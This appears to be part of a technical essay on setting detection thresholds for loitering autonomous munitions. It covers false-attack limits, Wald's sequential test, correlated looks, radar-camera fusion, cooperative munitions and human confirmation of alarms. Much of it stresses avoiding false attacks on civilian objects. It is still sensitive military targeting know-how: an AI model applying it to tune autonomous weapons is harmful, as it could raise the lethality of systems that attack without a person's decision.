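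| Scores of harmless objects | Found in a 1-hour mission | Found in a 6-hour mission | Found in a 9-hour mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 87% | 76% | 73% |
| Exponential tails | 7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Bell curve, plus one lookalike in 10,000 | 50% | 8% | 6% |

All the figures in this table are for d′ = 5. If a designer overlooked the lookalikes and kept the threshold at 4.3, the chance of a false attack per mission would be 10% instead of 1%. An 1,800-hour test would include about 36 lookalikes and expose the mistake, but only if the test area had as many lookalikes as the area where the munition will fly.

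### More clutter, more munitions, fewer targets

The next table changes one thing at a time in the six-hour case and goes back to the bell curve.

| Case | Threshold | Found at d′ = 3 | Found at d′ = 5 | Clean test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 objects an hour | 3.8 | 22% | 89% | 1,800 hours |
| 200 objects an hour | 4.3 | 10% | 76% | 1,800 hours |
| 2,000 objects an hour | 4.8 | 4% | 58% | 1,800 hours |
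| 200 an hour, 100 munitions sharing the 1% | 5.2 | 1% | 41% | 180,000 hours |

The test time is the same in the first three rows because the permitted rate per hour is the same, but each test has to take place over ground with the amount of clutter given in that row. The fleet is the hardest case. If each of the 100 munitions were allowed a 1% chance of a false attack, the chance of at least one false attack across the fleet would be 63%. A 1% limit for the whole fleet avoids this, but verifying it with a single drone would take about 20 years of continuous flight.

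Like any cap on false alarms, the 1% limit gives the same threshold no matter how rare targets are, but their rarity affects what share of the attacks are correct.

| Targets the munition inspects | Correct attacks at d′ = 3 | Correct attacks at d′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One per mission | 91% | 99% |
| One in ten missions | 49% | 88% |
| One in 100 missions | 9% | 43% |

In the last row, an object that just reaches the threshold has only a 6% chance of being a target at d′ = 5. The cap therefore needs to be combined with a posterior threshold, and the munition should use whichever of the two is stricter. If a false attack is ten times as bad as a miss and the munition meets one target in 100 missions, the likelihood-ratio rule gives a threshold of 5.3, at which the munition finds 38% of the targets. With one target per mission, the same rule gives 4.4, which is close to the cap.

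### Better evidence or a stricter threshold

Suppose the commander decides that a 1% chance of a false attack is too high and wants 0.1%. Raising the threshold achieves this, but with d′ = 3 it reduces the share of targets found from 10% to 4%. If engineers can raise d′ to 4, the system can meet the 0.1% limit and find 21% of the targets, about twice the original share.

A better sensor is one way to get this evidence. A waiting munition can also look again, which costs only time.

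### Looking until the evidence is strong enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, in which the number of looks isn't fixed beforehand. After each look, the system multiplies the likelihood ratios of all its looks at the object so far. If the product is above an upper bound, the system reports a target. If it is below a lower bound, the system dismisses the object. Otherwise it looks again. As Pollock explains, Wald tied the bounds to the error probabilities that the designer wants:

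upper bound ≈ hit rate / false alarm probability

lower bound ≈ (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false alarm probability)

For a 90% hit rate with 8.4 false alarms per million objects, the bounds are about 107,000 and 0.1. The system starts at 1, so it needs far more evidence to attack an object than to dismiss it.

Suppose the looks are independent and each has a d′ of only 1. A test with a fixed number of looks would need 32 at every object to reach these error probabilities. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs on average about 20 looks at a target and five at a harmless object. The true averages are slightly higher, because the last look usually takes the product a little past the bound. Since nearly all objects are harmless, the munition would take roughly 1,000 looks an hour instead of 6,400.

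Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer looks on average, whether the object is a target or not. *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026) reports a typical saving of up to 50% in the number of looks. The saving is larger here for harmless objects because the lower bound is much closer to the starting point than the upper bound is.

The test also keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this property in software that can raise an alarm at any moment while a camera follows a moving object. An ordinary threshold does not keep this limit when it is applied repeatedly. If the munition compared each of 32 independent looks with the threshold of 4.3 and attacked when any look passed it, the chance of a false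 attack per mission would rise from 1% to more than 25%.

A simpler method is to require several detections. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), on finding ships with radar satellites, gives the example of a sensor that detects a ship on 37% of looks. If the looks are independent, accepting a single detection in ten looks raises the hit rate to 99%, but it also increases false alarms. A false alarm probability of one in 1,000 per look would become about one in 100 over the ten looks.

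| Successes required in ten looks | Hit rate | False alarms per million objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 93% | 45 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.1 |

Three successes are enough to meet the limit of 8.4 per million with a sensor that misses most targets on a single look.

### When another look isn't worth it

Wald's test doesn't account for the resources each measurement uses. Pollock objected that it forces the designer to pick error probabilities arbitrarily, and showed that its approximations can fail. The shepherd in Pollock's wolf example calculates that he will need 0.6 measurements on average, but he has to take at least one. The approximations fail because a single measurement can move the likelihood ratio most of the way from one bound to the other.

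Wang, Hussein and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-Aware Bayesian Sequential Decision-Making for Search and Classification*, assign a penalty to each look. Their robot searches a large area and can examine only one place at a time, so each further look at one object delays the discovery of others. It looks again only if the expected reduction in errors outweighs the penalty for the delay, which depends on how much of the area is still uncertain. They treat every kind of error as equally bad, so a weapon would need different penalties for different errors. They also assume that the objects don't move and that repeated observations are independent.

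Wald's test works poorly for targets that arrive after it starts, because it assumes that the scene stays the same throughout. A munition watching a road junction would conclude after a few looks that the junction was empty, and would then have to start a new test. Each new test adds a chance of a false alarm, and one test a minute for six hours would use up almost a third of the mission's 1% allowance on a single junction. Pollock treated late arrival as a separate problem, with one penalty for announcing a target before it arrives and another that grows with the delay in announcing it afterward.

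### Looks that share their mistakes

A camera that takes 25 frames a second delivers 32 looks in little more than a second, but they are almost the same picture. For n looks of equal quality whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the best combination gives

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Two independent looks, each with d′ = 3, give a combined d′ of 4.24. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is 3.46. Under the six-hour limit, the system would find 48% of the targets with two independent looks and 20% with two correlated looks, compared with 10% with a single look. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of looks can't raise d′ above 4.24, the value for two independent looks. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) similarly describes how the ideal performance of a group of detectors listening for one signal depends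 on the number of detectors, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between their observations.

A correlation the designer doesn't know about is worse than a known one. If the designer adds the two scores and sets the threshold as though they were independent, the combined scores of harmless objects spread more widely than the designer expects. The false alarm probability is about 26 times the limit, and the chance of a false attack on a six-hour mission is 23% instead of 1%.

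Software experiments show similar overconfidence. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, a simulated robot looked for two signs in a building that also contained two false ones. A planner that treated nearby views as independent overestimated their value, and only 54% of the signs it reported were real. A planner that accounted for the correlation between views spread them apart, and 93% of the signs it reported were real. It also found more of the signs, although it travelled further. Each planner had only 20 runs, and the planners also differed in other ways. In a simpler setting with one sign, both did badly, at 20% and 24%.

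Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, give the example of a vehicle with three cameras. Two face forward and show nearly the same empty road, and their combined evidence that it is safe outweighs the evidence from a third, which shows a cyclist. When the researchers made the test views as strongly correlated as possible, existing methods lost between 7.5% and 35.7% of their accuracy, while a method that discounts repeated evidence lost 3.4%.

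A munition that circles an object changes its viewing angle, which removes some of the correlation, but the ground around the object stays the same. Recognition software can rely on that ground. Shaya also found this in the dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, where a network still named the right type 63% of the time with the vehicles removed. A patch of ground that makes a tractor look like a tank may therefore do so from every side.

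Seeing a target from several angles helps where researchers have measured the effect. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, trained networks to tell 93 ships apart by their radar echoes. Given the angle of view, the best network was right 79% of the time with one echo and 91% with a sequence. The sequences combined echoes from different times, so their angles varied more than they would along a real track. The gain would probably be smaller at sea.

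### A second type of sensor

A different sensor is more likely to make different mistakes. If the errors of two sensors are independent, their d′ values combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Combining a radar with d′ = 3 and a camera with d′ = 4 gives a d′ of 5. Under the six-hour limit, the radar alone would find 10% of the targets, the camera alone 38%, and the two together 76%, an improvement that almost no change of threshold could match.

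A second sensor can also remove the ceiling that lookalikes impose. If one harmless object in 10,000 looks exactly like a tank to the camera, but the radar rejects 99% of these lookalikes, they cause about one false alarm per million harmless objects. The system can then accept most real targets and still meet the false-alarm limit. The radar might reject a wooden decoy, but a decoy with metal reflectors might deceive both sensors.

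Two sensors on one aircraft are rarely fully independent. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that distance, poor image quality and obstructions make an object harder to name and to locate, so the two errors tend to occur together. Distance and obstructions can also affect a radar and a camera at the same time, so engineers need to measure the correlation between the sensors' errors under those conditions.

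### A sensitive stage before a strict one

Examining all 200 objects an hour with every sensor may take too long. The two-stage arrangement that Cazares recommends avoids this. In the cargo example, an operator can trust the first scanner when it clears an item, because only about one in 1,000 cleared items is dangerous. However, either stage can miss targets, and the second can't recover those missed by the first.

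For the munition, suppose both stages have a d′ of 3 and their errors are independent. The first stage uses the setting from the earlier examples, which passes 93% of targets and 7% of harmless objects, so the second stage examines only about 14 harmless objects an hour.

| How the munition uses the evidence | Targets found under the six-hour limit |
|---|---|
| One stage only | 10% |
| Sensitive first stage, then a strict second stage that ignores the first score | 23% |
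| Two equally strict stages, both of which an object must pass | 35% |
| Both scores added, for every object | 48% |
| Sensitive first stage, then both scores added | 47% |

In the usual design, the first stage reports only a "yes". This discards much of its evidence, because an object that barely passed is treated the same as one with an excellent score. If the first stage also reports its score, the munition gets nearly the full benefit of two sensors while using the second on 7% of the objects.

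### Several vehicles

Dunkel's *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002) simulated eight munitions that could check one another's findings before any of them attacked. Each munition mistook a false target for a real one in 20% of encounters, and each attack had a 50% chance of destroying a real target. The table gives the average results per mission.

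| False targets per km² | Targets destroyed, each alone | False attacks, each alone | Targets destroyed, with checks | False attacks, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 0 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.35 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 3.72 | 1.78 | 0.41 |

When there were no false targets, the checks took search time and the group destroyed slightly fewer targets. In the most cluttered setting, the checks cut false attacks by almost 90%, and the group destroyed more targets because it wasted fewer munitions on false ones.

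Sharing targets without checking them had no such benefit. When any munition could attack whatever another had reported, one mistaken report could lead several munitions to attack. In the most cluttered setting, the best rule Dunkel's method found for such a group was never to attack.

The simulation favours the checks because it draws each classification independently of earlier ones and of the angle of view. Two munitions therefore make the same mistake in 4% of cases, and three in 0.8%. Real munitions with the same software would probably share mistakes far more often. Dunkel also assumed that messages always reach every munition, which jamming would prevent. The direction of the result is believable, but a real group would probably gain less from the checks unless its members carried different sensors or software.

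### When to stop

Under the bell curve, if the munition keeps meeting targets at the same rate and d′ is 5, a nine-hour search finds about 44% more targets than a six-hour search, with the same 1% chance of a false attack. With one lookalike in 10,000, a nine-hour search finds no more targets than a one-hour search, because the permitted hit rate falls in inverse proportion to search time, from 50% for one hour to 6% for nine.

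A designer who doesn't know how common lookalikes are should therefore start with a short time limit and extend it only when tests over similar ground support a longer one. The area may also be empty, which is another reason to stop early. Within the limit, a constant threshold is reasonable, because the value of continuing has little effect on the threshold when false attacks carry a heavy penalty.

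### Tying the threshold to local clutter

A munition can count the objects it inspects without identifying them. If it inspects 2,000 an hour instead of the 200 the planner expected, and its threshold stays at 4.3, its chance of a false attack in six hours rises to about 10%. It should raise the threshold as the count rises, or end the search. At d′ = 5, the likelihood-ratio rule adds about 0.46 standard deviations to the threshold for every tenfold increase in harmless objects per target.

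Radars that adjust to their background do something similar at a smaller scale. They often average the strength of the echoes around each point and set the threshold at a fixed multiple of that average. A second target nearby can raise the average too much. If one of 16 neighbouring echoes is 50 times as strong as each of the others, the threshold rises about fourfold, and one tank in a convoy may hide the next. The survey by Zhou and colleagues cites several papers on thresholds for scenes with more than one target.

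Neither adjustment helps when the type of clutter changes. At harvest, a farm district may have its usual number of vehicles, but far more of them may resemble a target, so planners also need to update the map of where the munition may search.

### Not attacking when the base rate is unknown

A successful test of 1,800 hours supports a false alarm probability of no more than 8.4 in a million. If the hit rate is 76%, an alarm then multiplies the odds of a target by at least 90,000 on average. The alarm is at least 91% likely to be true only where at least one object in about 9,000 is a target. At 200 objects an hour, that means at least one target every 45 hours. With d′ = 3 and a hit rate of 10%, the same reliability requires at least one target every six hours.

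If nobody can give good reasons to expect that many targets, the tests can't justify an attack at 91% certainty, and the munition should by default pass over the object or report it to a person. Planners who can only give a range should use its lower end. Suppose a false attack is ten times as bad as a miss and the munition will encounter between one target per mission and one per 100 missions. At d′ = 5, planning for the lower figure reduces the share of targets found from 73% to 38%. Better intelligence about the area would recover some of that loss without changing the munition.

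### Counting the operator's errors

If a person has to confirm each alarm, the machine can use a lower threshold for the same risk, though the person will also reject some real targets. The table keeps the 1% limit for a six-hour mission and assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's.

| Confirmation | Found at d′ = 3 | Found at d′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 76% |
| Person accepts 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 20% | 80% |
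| Person accepts 69% of true alarms and 50% of false ones | 9% | 55% |

A good check doubles a weak system's hits but adds few to a strong system's. With a poor check, both systems perform worse than they would without one at the same risk. There may still be legal or moral reasons to require a check, but the designer shouldn't lower the machine's threshold because of a poor one.

An army has to test which row describes its operators, who may tire, expect too few targets or trust the machine too much. If an operator rejected 30 consecutive false alarms, the army could be 95% confident that he or she accepts no more than about 10% of them. In the second row, the machine raises one false alarm every 60 hours, so collecting 30 on real missions would take 1,800 hours. Trainers would have to insert recorded false alarms among the real alarms, much as airports insert images of bombs into baggage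 scans, and make sure that confirming a test alarm could not release a weapon.
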